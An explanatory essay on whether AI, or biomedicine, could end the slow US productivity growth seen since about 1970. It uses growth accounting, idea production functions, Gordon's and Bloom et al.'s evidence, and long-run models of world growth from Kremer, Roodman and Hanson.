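# Whether AI Could End the Long Period of Slow Technological Change, and How Biomedicine Compares

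## The question, and the economics needed to follow it

Economists use the term "technological change" to mean any improvement in what people can produce from a given amount of work, equipment and materials. It is the main reason people in rich countries live so much better than their great-grandparents did. By the usual measures, it has been slower since about 1970 than in the half-century before, and rapid progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has raised the question of whether that slow period is about to end.

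The American economist Tyler Cowen argued that AI is ending a long period of slow technological change, and added in passing that biomedicine might do the same. He made the argument in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (March 2023), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes. Nearly everyone alive in the United States, he wrote, has lived their whole life with American dominance over much of the world and an "absence of truly radical technological change". He then drew conclusions about how to think about the danger of AI to human survival. Those conclusions rest on the historical claim, so the first thing to settle is whether AI, or medicine with or without AI's help, is really ending a long period of slow change.

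### What "radical change" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "radical". It can mean faster measured growth in output per person or per hour. It can mean faster improvement in what the technology can do, whatever the effect on output. It can also mean upheaval in how people live, including which jobs exist, who has status and power, and how long people stay healthy. These often occur together, but in several historical cases they did not.

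Computing is the plainest case of capability racing ahead while measured growth stayed put. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer now gives its owner about 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet US growth has stayed near 2 percent a year for 150 years. Charles Jones is one of the leading theorists of economic growth, and a longer extract from his essay in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) extends the point to electric light, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet. Each changed living standards profoundly, and none of them visibly moved the long-run growth rate. (It is possible that growth would have sagged without them, so that a steady stream of great inventions was the price of staying at 2 percent.)

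Cowen's own comparison is the printing press, which he credits with helping to bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions and connects with the religious wars of the seventeenth century. Dittmar's *Information technology and economic change* reports that economists have found no macroeconomic evidence of the press's impact, but it does find a large effect in individual cities. European cities where printers had set up presses in the 1400s grew 60 percent faster between 1500 and 1600 than otherwise similar cities.

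Measured economic growth was slow even during the Industrial Revolution, which was revolutionary because growth continued for generations. In a column excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI* (2023), Cowen notes that the British economy grew by about 0.6 percent a year from 1760 to 1780, the period often described as the revolution's take-off, and by about 2.4 percent a year at its fastest, from 1831 to 1873.

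A poor country can also grow much faster than 2 percent a year, and transform its people's lives, by adopting machines and methods already in use elsewhere, without anyone inventing anything. Medical progress is hard to measure for a different reason. Gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of a country's output, includes spending on treatment but does not count an extra year of healthy life as output. Conversable Economist raises the possibility that AI's gains to health will matter more for human well-being than its effect on growth. If so, a medical revolution might barely show up in the usual economic statistics.

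Cowen's position makes more sense once these meanings are separated. Five months after announcing the end of the calm, he guessed that advanced AI would add only a quarter to a half of a percentage point to annual US growth. He repeated the half-point figure in February 2025 in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen 2025), where he stresses that he is optimistic about what the models will be able to do and that his doubts concern the people and institutions around them. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) includes a description of a keynote in which he still expects growth to rise from about 2 percent to about 2.5 percent, with many people disoriented and some of the old world's winners worse off. He is forecasting highly capable AI and great upheaval with modest measured growth, which is roughly what the printing press brought.

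The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas similarly separate capability from growth in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026). They accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but think growth above 10 percent a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and regard 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. A weak growth figure is therefore poor evidence against Cowen's claim, and a run of AI breakthroughs does little to show that an economic boom is coming. However, the version of the claim that Cowen seems to care about most, upheaval, is the hardest to test because it has no yardstick, whereas growth has an agreed one and capability has several partial ones.

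### Productivity and growth accounting

Frontier growth is growth in economies that already use the best methods available. These economies cannot get richer by copying others, so their long-run growth depends on new ideas. The United States usually represents the frontier.

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It can rise because each worker has more equipment, because the workforce becomes more skilled, or because people get more out of the same equipment and the same skills. Total factor productivity (TFP) tries to isolate that last source. It is the part of output growth left over after subtracting the contributions of labour and capital, where capital means equipment, buildings, software and the like:

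TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

Each input's share is its part of total costs, and the calculation is called growth accounting. In 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), output in American private business outside farming grew 2.6 percent, capital 2.7 percent and labour 1.1 percent. The labour figure counts both extra hours and a shift towards more skilled workers. The published totals imply a capital share of roughly three-eighths, so the inputs together grew by 0.375 × 2.7 + 0.625 × 1.1, or 1.7 percent. That leaves about 0.9 percent for TFP, compared with the 0.8 percent the Bureau calculates from unrounded data.

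The same accounts break down labour productivity, which rose 2.2 percent that year. More capital per hour contributed 0.9 of a percentage point, a more skilled workforce 0.4, and TFP 0.8 (the parts sum to 2.1 because of rounding). This breakdown matters for AI because a company that fills a building with AI servers is adding capital, so much of the extra output will appear under capital per hour. Only what the servers yield beyond their measured contribution as capital counts towards TFP. An investment boom can therefore raise labour productivity for some years with little change in TFP.

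TFP is the usual proxy for technological progress, but because it is a leftover, it also picks up economies of scale, better management, the movement of workers and money from weak firms to strong ones, and measurement error. Its growth also varies from year to year. The Bureau estimates that TFP grew 1.5 percent in 2024 and about half that in 2025, compared with an average of 0.9 percent a year since 1987. For some countries, the estimates are very uncertain. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares two sources on China after 1978. One puts TFP growth at 3.6 percent a year and the other puts it close to zero, largely because they use different data for Chinese output. American data are much more reliable, but a difference of a few tenths of a point over a few years is still weak evidence that the pace of technological change has shifted.

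### Levels and growth rates

Growth rates are hard to picture because they compound. Moll and Imas suggest first deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the annual growth rate required. For people to be twice as rich in 15 years, an economy must grow 4.7 percent a year, since 1.047 to the 15th power is about 2. For them to be ten times as rich, it must grow 16.6 percent a year.

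| Annual growth | Size after 15 years | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 2.5% | 1.4 times | 2.1 times |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 51 times | 2,600 times |

The bottom row is the threshold for what economists call explosive growth, in which world output rises by more than 30 percent a year, about ten times recent rates. The table assumes that the new rate begins at once. If growth instead stays at 2 percent for the first five years, doubling by year 15 requires growth of 6.1 percent a year for the remaining ten.

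Small differences in growth also add up over time. In his column, Cowen projects US income per person over 50 years, starting from nearly $80,000. It reaches almost $215,000 at 2 percent annual growth and almost $275,000 at 2.5 percent. No one would notice the extra half-point in a given year, but after 50 years it makes income per person more than a quarter higher than it would be at 2 percent.

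An invention can make an economy richer without changing its long-run growth rate. Economists call this a level effect, and they call a permanent rise in the growth rate a growth effect. If a new tool makes the economy 10 percent richer and takes ten years to spread, it adds a little under one percentage point to annual growth for those ten years and nothing afterwards. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the light bulb, which stopped boosting productivity growth once every workplace had electric light. The paper contrasts it with the electric dynamo, which raised growth for longer because it kept prompting further inventions and new factory layouts, and with the microscope, which made research itself more productive. According to the paper, inventions like the microscope produce a sustained increase in growth. Whether they do depends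 on how research turns into technology.

### How research turns into technology

The standard tool for that question is the idea production function, an equation that goes back to work by Jones in 1995. In words, the growth rate of technology depends on how much research people do and on how far technology has already come. In symbols:

g = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, usually TFP, and g is its growth rate. R is research effort, which economists measure by the number of researchers or by research spending adjusted for researchers' wages. θ (theta) is a constant that captures how productive research is in general.

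The exponent λ (lambda) measures duplication among researchers. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is below 1, progress less than doubles because some researchers repeat each other's work or get in each other's way, which economists call "stepping on toes". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on AI-driven technological progress, uses a value of three-quarters, at which doubling research effort makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

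The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β equal to 2, each doubling of the level of technology cuts the growth that a fixed number of researchers can produce to a quarter. Computer chips provide direct evidence of this kind of decline. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated that keeping up the regular doubling of chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so research productivity, the progress per unit of research effort, had fallen by the same factor.

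Now suppose technology grows at a constant rate, as it roughly has at the frontier. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log g = log θ + λ · log R − β · log A

If g is constant, the left-hand side does not change over time, so the changes on the right must cancel. The logarithm of R rises at the growth rate of research effort, and the logarithm of A rises at g. Hence λ × (growth of R) = β × g, or

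g = (λ/β) × growth of R

This is the steady state. Progress at a constant rate requires research effort that keeps growing, because each advance makes the next one harder.

If λ/β = 0.5, research effort must grow 4 percent a year to sustain technological progress of 2 percent a year. At those rates, technology doubles and research effort roughly quadruples in 35 years. With λ = 1 and β = 2, the fourfold effort would by itself make progress four times as fast, but the doubled level of technology cuts that rate to a quarter, so progress stays at 2 percent a year.

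If research effort stopped growing in this example, progress would continue but gradually slow. The growth rate would be down to 1 percent after 25 years, and technology would take 75 years to double instead of 35.

If the number of researchers doubles overnight and then keeps growing at 4 percent a year as before, progress jumps from 2 percent to 4 percent a year, but the faster advance also uses up the easier ideas sooner. The rate falls to about 3 percent after 10 years and about 2.3 percent after 35, and eventually returns to 2 percent. Technology ends up about 41 percent above its old path. In the long run this is only a level effect, though for the first two decades it would be hard to distinguish from a growth effect. A single improvement in research methods, such as the microscope, also gives only a temporary boost to growth, because it raises θ once and the boost wears off as long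 as β is above zero. The sustained increase that Baily and colleagues describe would require methods to keep improving, or ideas to stop getting harder to find.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the theory, reports an estimate from Bloom and colleagues that λ/β is about one-third. A later estimate, which allows for a fall in researchers' average ability as research took in a larger share of the population, is about three-fifths. To keep technology advancing at 2 percent a year, research effort has to grow 6 percent a year if the ratio is one-third, or 3.3 percent if it is three-fifths.

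The ratio is easier to estimate than λ and β separately, because the steady state depends only on the ratio. Trammell and Korinek point out that the data used by Bloom and colleagues cannot show whether λ and β are both very high or both very low. This does not matter for the distant future, but it matters a great deal for the next few decades. If λ is 0.1 and β is 0.2, the ratio is still one-half, but doubling the number of researchers raises progress only from 2 percent to 2.14 percent a year, and the 41 percent gain takes centuries to arrive. A sudden, large increase in researchers, human or AI, would then change little within a lifetime. Statistical methods have not settled the matter either. Erdil and colleagues found that adding a measure of research effort often fails to improve the equation's fit over a version with λ set to zero, in which research effort has no effect. That probably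 reflects poor data more than useless research, but it means that λ, one of the two numbers that matter most for a forecast about AI, is largely a matter of judgement.

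## How slow technological change has been since about 1970

Output per hour of work in the United States grew by 2.82 percent a year between 1920 and 1970, and by 1.62 percent a year between 1970 and 2014. Both figures come from *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (Gordon, 2016), which summarises the economist Robert Gordon's history of American living standards since 1870. If the earlier rate had continued, an hour's work in 2014 would have produced about two-thirds more than it did.

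Gordon splits this growth into the contributions of education, capital per hour and TFP. The contributions of education and capital were about the same before and after 1970, so TFP accounts for nearly all of the slowdown. He also reports that TFP grew almost three times as fast in 1920–1970 as afterwards. With a gap of 1.2 points, that ratio implies that TFP grew roughly 1.8 percent a year before 1970 and 0.6 percent after.

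Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, criticize TFP as a measure of innovation, but they also calculate that American TFP rose 33 percent between 1970 and 2019, just before generative AI. That is again about 0.6 percent a year. The official average since 1987 is higher, at 0.9 percent a year, but still only half the earlier pace. It also covers only private business outside farming and starts after the worst years.

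| Period | Growth in US output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1890–1920 | 1.50% |
| 1920–1970 | 2.82% |
| 1970–1994 | about 1.5% |
| 1994–2004 | 2.26% |
| 2006–2016 | 0.97% |

Gordon gives all these rates directly except the one for 1970–1994, which follows from his averages for longer periods. Growth was faster from 1994 to 2004, when companies replaced paper, card catalogues and filing cabinets with networked computers. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, puts growth in that decade at roughly 3 percent a year. Gordon's figure is lower, and much of the difference is probably because his covers the whole economy, while economists more often quote figures for business alone. The faster growth soon faded. It looks like a one-time rise in the level of productivity, since an office can get rid of its filing cabinets only once. The decade to 2016 had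 the slowest productivity growth in American records, according to Gordon (2018), in *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation*.

This slowdown is hard to see in the steady 2 percent growth of American GDP per person. Between 1920 and 1970, hours worked per person fell each year, which held growth in output per person to 2.46 percent. After 1970, hours per person stopped falling, largely because more women took paid jobs. Growth in output per person therefore slowed only to 1.75 percent a year through 2006, even though productivity growth had dropped by more than a percentage point.

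The first row of the table shows that productivity grew no faster in 1890–1920 than it has since 1970, so slow growth might be normal. Gordon suggested this in *U.S. Economic Growth Since 1870*, when the slowdown was about 25 years old, and proposed that economists should be trying to explain the speed-up after 1913. Crafts (2016), in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, agrees that TFP growth peaked in the mid-twentieth century but is not persuaded by Gordon's claim that the Second World War caused a great leap forward. On either view, growth since 1970 has been slow compared with an exceptional half-century.

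### Inventions that could happen only once

Cowen had offered his own explanation in *The Great Stagnation* (2011). He argued that the United States had grown rich on "low-hanging fruit", meaning free land, the great technologies of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and many bright children with little schooling. Most of it was gone by the 1970s. He thought the internet gave people a great deal of enjoyment but created little revenue and few jobs. The book's subtitle said America would eventually feel better, so in his 2023 post about AI he was announcing a recovery he had expected.

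Gordon bases his explanation on a cluster of "Great Inventions" in the late nineteenth century, above all electricity and the internal combustion engine. Over the next hundred years, these inventions and other advances, such as clean running water and waste disposal, transformed nearly every part of daily life. Work moved from fields to air-conditioned buildings, machines replaced much of the manual labor in housework, and life expectancy at birth rose from 45 to 72.

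Many of these gains have a limit. In 1890, 22 percent of American babies died in infancy. Once that figure is below 1 percent, no discovery can lower it by another 21 points. A home can get electric light or an indoor bathroom for the first time only once. Computing has no such obvious limit. Gordon thinks progress after 1970 went mostly into entertainment, communication and the handling of information. Progress slowed in food, clothing, housing, transport, health and working conditions.

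The argument is convincing about the past but less so about the future. Nobody can invent electric light again, but something of similar importance may still be left to invent. Gordon himself does not say that innovation is over. He forecast productivity growth of 1.20 percent a year for 2015–2040, which is his average for 1970–1994 and 2004–2015 minus 0.18 of a percentage point for slower gains in education. Believers in AI reject the forecast's assumption that those 25 years will resemble the slow stretches of the previous 45, with nothing like the computer burst.

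### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

A more general explanation is that each advance uses up some of the easier discoveries. Bloom and colleagues tested this on far more than computer chips, measuring research productivity as a ratio:

research productivity = growth rate of the technology ÷ effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the average earnings of men with university degrees. It measures how many skilled people the money could have hired, and it gives less weight to less able researchers if they earn less. If a fixed number of researchers could sustain a fixed rate of growth, as many theories of growth assume, the ratio of the growth rate to the effective number of researchers would stay constant.

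Research productivity in the American economy as a whole fell by a factor of 41 between the 1930s and the early 2000s, because research effort rose 23-fold while growth in total factor productivity fell by a bit less than half. At that rate research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same pace.

Economists who believed in constant research productivity responded to figures like these by pointing out that a larger economy makes more kinds of products, so the number of researchers working on each product might not have risen. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked at individual technologies, using the best measure of progress they could find for each.

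| Measure of progress | Years | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| Years of life saved, cancer | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | 5-fold |
| Years of life saved, heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold |

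The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. For chips, research productivity fell between 8-fold and 26-fold, depending on how much of each company's research budget counts as chip research. The crop figures in the table include only research on better seeds. When Bloom and colleagues add research on pesticides and other crop protection, the fall for corn shrinks to 12-fold, and research productivity for cotton rises.

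Spending on individual diseases is hard to find, so published clinical trials serve as the measure of research input for cancer and heart disease. In 1985 each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006 the figure was just over one. It had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, however, so discoveries in a field may become easier before they become harder. The drug figures, which had fallen 11-fold by 2007, also improved after that. The long decline in drug research productivity, known as Eroom's law, has its own causes.

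As a further check, they examined publicly traded companies, using growth in sales, employment or market value as a rough measure of successful innovation. Research productivity fell in more than 85 percent of the firms, by around 10 percent a year on average. These data are weaker, because a company can grow for many reasons unrelated to research.

Chips are the most famous case of ideas becoming harder to find, but relative to how much the technology improved, the effect was smaller there than in any other case. In the idea production function, β, which measures this effect, is only about 0.2 for chips, compared with 3.4 for the whole economy. Research productivity in chips fell so far because companies kept adding researchers, which made chip density grow by 35 percent a year. A technology can advance very quickly for decades while its research productivity collapses, as long as funding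 continues.

The growing difficulty of finding new ideas cannot alone explain the slow period. Research productivity has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s. It fell about fivefold between the 1930s and the 1960s, when American productivity was growing faster than ever, and eightfold after that. So after 1970, either the balance between rising difficulty and rising research effort must have changed, or something outside research did. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* similarly concludes that this balance only partly explains the past half-century of slower growth.

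### What the critics get right

Guzey and colleagues point out that the study's conclusions depend on what counts as one idea. Chip makers added over a million times as many transistors per chip in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity in chips therefore rose about 64,000-fold if one idea adds a fixed number of transistors, but fell 18-fold if one idea adds a fixed percentage. Bloom and colleagues use percentages for chips and crops but years of life for medicine. Their reason is that life expectancy has historically risen in a straight line, but crop yields have also risen in roughly a straight line.

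In a reply printed with the critique, Bloom and colleagues accept that ideas have no natural unit. They ask whether exponential growth, meaning growth at a steady percentage rate, is getting harder to achieve. If even straight-line progress takes exponentially more research, then exponential progress must be harder still. This is a good answer for judging the slow period, because economists define that period by percentage growth rates. But it also means that the study's title overstates its finding. The study shows that a given percentage improvement now takes more work, not that people have fewer good ideas.

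Guzey and colleagues also try to argue away the 18-fold decline in research productivity for chips. They cut it to eightfold by leaving out research unrelated to semiconductors, as Bloom and colleagues do in one of their own variants. They then halve it because semiconductors now have many uses besides processors, and divide by four assuming that the best engineers have moved to software, which leaves no decline. The last two steps are guesses, and Guzey and colleagues themselves say they find a constant number of researchers implausible.

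Their argument against TFP is stronger. American TFP fell by about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose 16 percent and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its output per person had doubled and Italians clearly did not know less about technology. TFP evidently depends on how well an economy uses existing knowledge as well as on how fast people invent, and the two can diverge for decades.

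### If the inventions kept coming

That possibility has become a serious alternative to the idea that discoveries are running out. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) followed the patents of American firms over 45 years. They found that firms obtain more patents per unit of research than they used to, and that productivity still grows faster at firms whose patenting grows faster. The decline has been in the part of productivity growth that patents don't account for.

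An article in the magazine Asterisk describes an earlier version, which found that the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending had risen by half since 1977, though the data were too noisy to be sure it had risen at all. The number of "breakthrough" patents per research dollar had tripled. A patent counts as a breakthrough if its wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. The telephone and the typewriter both qualify. Meanwhile, the stock market's valuation of the average patent had fallen.

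Asterisk concludes that markets have become worse at rewarding innovators. It cites research on American firms in which productivity within each firm kept growing at its old rate while less productive firms gained market share. It also describes research finding that weaker firms now catch up more slowly with the leaders in their industry. The cause is not settled, but possible explanations include market power, regulation and poorly functioning finance.

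Patents are an unreliable measure, though. Companies can file more of them for legal reasons without inventing more, and the wording test may favour fast-growing fields in which thousands of later patents share a vocabulary. Fort and colleagues have shown that growth per researcher can fall even if invention per researcher does not, but they haven't shown that today's inventions matter as much as those of the 1950s.

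Falling research productivity may instead mean that researchers produce as much as ever but their work breaks less new ground. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists this decline in disruptiveness among the rival interpretations. Park, Leahey and Funk made the best-known case for it in *Nature* in 2023, using an index based on citations. A paper scores high if later authors cite it without also citing the works it built on, which suggests that it superseded them, and low if they cite both. Average scores for papers and patents fell steeply between about 1950 and 2010.

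Holst and colleagues replied in 2024 that faulty records produce most of this decline. If a database lists no references for a paper, it can't count later papers that cite both the paper and its references, so the paper automatically receives the highest possible score. These gaps are more common in older records, and most of the decline disappeared once Holst and colleagues allowed for them. The tripling of breakthrough patents is also evidence against a decline, so the claim about disruptiveness adds little to the case for a technological slowdown.

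### Institutions, ageing and services

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economic historian at Oxford, argues in *How Progress Ends* (2025) that progress can stall or reverse when entrenched institutions keep new ideas from transforming society, according to a summary of an interview published by ECGI, a corporate governance institute. Frey sees a long-running tension between decentralised innovation and centralised bureaucracy, and thinks both the United States and China may be heading for stagnation.

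Frey's account fits the finding that inventions now do less for growth. If it is right, AI probably won't end the slow period simply by producing more inventions. The timing is harder to explain. Productivity slowed in most industrial countries in the 1970s, under quite different governments and legal systems, so a specifically American failure cannot be the main cause. Gordon points out that American patent law and similar institutions were also relatively stable during the earlier boom, when the great inventions arrived, and he believes that inventors were responding to technological opportunities. Institutions may well have held back the use of new technology since 1970, but Frey's account better explains why a slowdown lasts than why this one began when it did.

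In *Fully Grown* (2020), the economist Dietrich Vollrath attributes most of the slowdown in American growth since about 2000 to smaller families and an ageing population, and a further part to a shift in spending from goods to services. Both changes result from prosperity, so he regards slower growth as a sign of success.

Gordon's figures allow a rough test of how much ageing explains the slowdown. Growth in output per person was 1.40 percentage points lower in 2006–2016 than in 1970–2006. Fewer hours of work per person account for 0.62 points of that fall, and slower productivity growth for the other 0.78. Most of the drop in the share of adults in the workforce after 2007 came from the retirement of the baby-boom generation, so demography explains a good deal of the later slowdown. It doesn't explain the earlier slowdown after 1970, because the change in hours per person partly offset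 that slowdown and the whole fall came from productivity.

The shift to services could have slowed productivity growth throughout the period. Services make up about 80 percent of the American economy, and Gordon cites the economic historian Gregory Clark's observation that many service jobs, such as cooking, cleaning and serving food, have changed so little that a fourteenth-century worker could learn them quickly. As spending moves towards such work, average productivity growth falls even if technology in every industry advances as fast as before. Clark also calculates that over 80 percent of corporate research takes place in industries that produce less than 5 percent of the economy's value added. On this account, technology may have advanced as fast as before in the industries where people were working on it, while those industries' share of spending shrank.

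### Free goods and missing output

The slowdown may be partly an illusion, because official statistics miss much of what digital technology provides. When Wikipedia displaced the printed *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, readers gained a far larger encyclopedia, but the revenue from selling the old one dropped out of GDP. Guzey and colleagues ask readers to imagine earning $200,000 a year and having to give up either half their salary or the internet. Anyone who would rather give up the money values the internet at $100,000 a year or more, and almost none of that value appears in GDP.

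These gains are real, but they can explain the slowdown only if the statistics miss more now than they did before 1970. Gordon argues that they miss less. Output figures for the earlier period left out most of the value of running water, indoor toilets and the survival of children. The official price index did not include cars until 1936, so it missed the years when they improved enormously. According to Gordon, Crafts estimated that counting the value of falling death rates triples growth in living standards in both 1900–1929 and 1929–1950.

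Health gains have continued since 1950, but more slowly. American life expectancy at birth rose by about 3.8 years per decade in the first half of the twentieth century and by about 1.8 years per decade afterward, according to Bloom and colleagues. Better measurement would therefore raise measured growth in both periods, and on the evidence so far it would probably raise it more in the earlier one. Fully counting the value of free digital services might change that, but only if their value were very large.

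### Slow in what sense

The day after Cowen's post appeared, the economics writer Noah Smith praised it but rejected its premise, writing that people had been living with "truly radical technological change for over a decade" (Smith 2023). He gave no examples, but smartphones and social media are the obvious ones. They changed how billions of people spend their time, follow politics and meet their partners, which is radical change by any ordinary standard, whatever the productivity statistics show.

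Even Gordon describes progress since 1970 as both dazzling and disappointing. The dazzling progress was in computing and communication, where capability grew faster than in almost any earlier technology. Cowen's phrase about an absence of radical change is wrong if it covers those fields, but it is much more accurate for the rest of material life. Someone from the 2020s would find an American kitchen, car or airliner of 1970 familiar, while a household of 1920 that skipped to 1970 would have found most of its daily work transformed. It is also well established that productivity growth has slowed, though the cause is disputed. A burst of invention would end the productivity slowdown only if it reached the large parts of the economy that computers left mostly unchanged.

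## Why growth sped up for centuries and then settled at 2 percent

The slowdown after 1970 took a little over a percentage point off American productivity growth. That is small compared with the change over the past few thousand years, when the growth rate of the world economy rose more than fiftyfold. People who expect AI to bring much faster growth often start from this longer history, because it makes steady growth look recent and possibly temporary.

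### World output since antiquity

Nobody measured output in the ancient world, so economic historians calculate it by multiplying a rough estimate of population by a rougher estimate of output per person. The standard income estimates come from Angus Maddison, who put the world's average annual income at $467 in the year 1, $453 in 1000 and $566 in 1500. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, builds on those figures and assumes a subsistence income of $400 for 10,000 BC. For population, Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, lists 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1, 265 million in 1000 and 425 million in 1500.

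Multiplying the two series gives the first three rows of the table. The row for 1750 uses a doubling time from *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998), and the last row comes from *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson 2021).

| Period | Growth of world output, per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to year 1 | 0.04% | 1,800 years |
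| Year 1 to 1000 | 0.04% | 1,700 years |
| 1000 to 1500 | 0.14% | 500 years |
| Around 1750 | 0.7% | about a century |
| Since 1900 | about 3% | 20–30 years |

Almost all economic growth before 1500 was population growth. Population rose about a hundredfold between 10,000 BC and 1500, while income per person rose by some 40 percent. Growth also sped up unevenly. On Kremer's figures, population grew by about 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 200 BC, and did not grow that fast again until the eleventh century. Population then stood still in the thirteenth century, during the Mongol invasions, and shrank in the fourteenth with the Black Death.

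### How ideas and people fed each other

The economist Michael Kremer explained the long acceleration with two assumptions. The first is that any number of people can use an idea without wearing it out, and that each person is equally likely to have a good one however many others there are. Twice as many people then produce twice as many ideas, and everyone can use all of them. In terms of the idea production function, everybody counts as a researcher, λ is 1 and β is 0, so that

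growth of technology = θ × P

where P is the size of the population.

The second assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. When income per person rises above a certain level, population grows until crowding on the land pushes income back down. Technology therefore determines how many people there are. If s is the share of output that goes to landowners, holding income per person constant requires technology to rise in proportion to P^s, which means

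growth of population = growth of technology ÷ s = (θ/s) × P

With a land share of one-third, a doubling of technology eventually supports eight times as many people at the old standard of living.

Suppose farmers learn to rotate their crops. Harvests improve, more children survive, and after some generations the population has grown enough that the average person is no better off than before. But there are now more people to think of the next improvement, so it arrives sooner. That improvement lets the population grow further, and the following improvement arrives sooner still.

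In Kremer's equation, doubling the population also doubles its growth rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. This is faster than exponential growth, in which the doubling time never changes. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the next three take 500, 250 and 125. Infinitely many doublings take a total of only 2,000 years, at which point the equation gives an infinite population.

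*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of population estimates and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion. An absurd result like this means some condition behind the equation has to fail before the date arrives, but the equation could still have been right about earlier centuries.

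Kremer also allowed for ideas getting harder to find. Population growth is then proportional to P^(λ − sβ), and it accelerates as long as λ/β is larger than the land share. Modern estimates of λ/β run from about one-third to three-fifths. Kremer considers one-third a generous figure for the land share, and with that figure the lowest estimate sits exactly on the boundary, where growth is merely exponential. He also tries a land share of one-tenth in a version where people can accumulate tools and buildings, and there the loop accelerates comfortably under either estimate. (Whether a ratio estimated from modern laboratories applies to medieval farmers is anyone's guess.)

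He tested the theory by comparing population growth with population size over a million years. Each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth per year, and the fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the theory requires. Excluding the data from before 200 BC barely changes the result. He also compared societies that had no contact with one another. Davidson reports that the ranking of five such regions by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BC. The probability of a perfect match by chance is only 1 in 120, although small, remote regions may have lagged for other reasons too.

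### What broke the loop

In the simple model, population adjusts immediately to every gain in technology. In Kremer's fuller version, it adjusts with a lag, so as technology speeds up, population growth falls behind and income per person starts to rise. At low incomes, richer families have more surviving children, but beyond some point they have fewer. This is partly because parents with higher wages give up more income when they spend time raising a child, and partly because parents with more education tend to want smaller families.

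This fall in births is part of what demographers call the demographic transition. Davidson dates the break to around 1880, when people in the richer countries began having fewer children even as their incomes rose. From then on, extra output raised incomes without increasing the population. The rest of the world followed later. According to Roodman, the average woman had about five children in the early 1950s and about two and a half by 2015–20. World population growth peaked at around 2 percent a year in the 1960s and had halved by the time he wrote.

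Without the loop, growth at the frontier depends on how fast research effort grows, as in the steady state of the idea production function. Research effort kept growing because populations were still rising and a larger share of people went into research. As a result, income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, even as electricity and computers arrived.

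Roodman finds this steadiness harder to explain than the acceleration. If output feeds back into every input, including workers, machines, skills and technology, growth almost always speeds up or dies away rather than settling at a constant positive rate. Economists get steady growth out of such models by assuming that some input, usually population, grows at a fixed rate regardless of output. But American population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, and growth in income per person did not fall with it. The rising share of people doing research can make up the difference, but only for a while. The 2 percent rate may be due in large part to trends that happened to offset each other.

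If so, any end to steady growth without AI would most likely be a slowdown. Even in the United Nations' high projection, population growth slows to 0.7 percent a year by 2100. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, calls stagnation highly plausible and gives at least a 25 percent probability that, by the end of the century, the world economy will be growing slowly enough to take about 50 years to double.

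A fall in the number of researchers would be worse than a slowdown. Suppose λ = 1, β = 2, and technology now advances by 2 percent a year. If research effort shrank by 1 percent a year from now on, each year's progress would be smaller than the last, and technology would never exceed about 2.2 times its present level.

### A long acceleration or a few jumps

The loop predicts that growth speeds up gradually, but the same estimates can also look like a series of jumps. The economist Robin Hanson divides history into growth modes, each with its own constant rate. In his preferred fit, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry. If the next mode is faster by a similar factor, the economy would double about every two weeks. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson says the data weakly suggest a change within a century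 to a doubling time of days.

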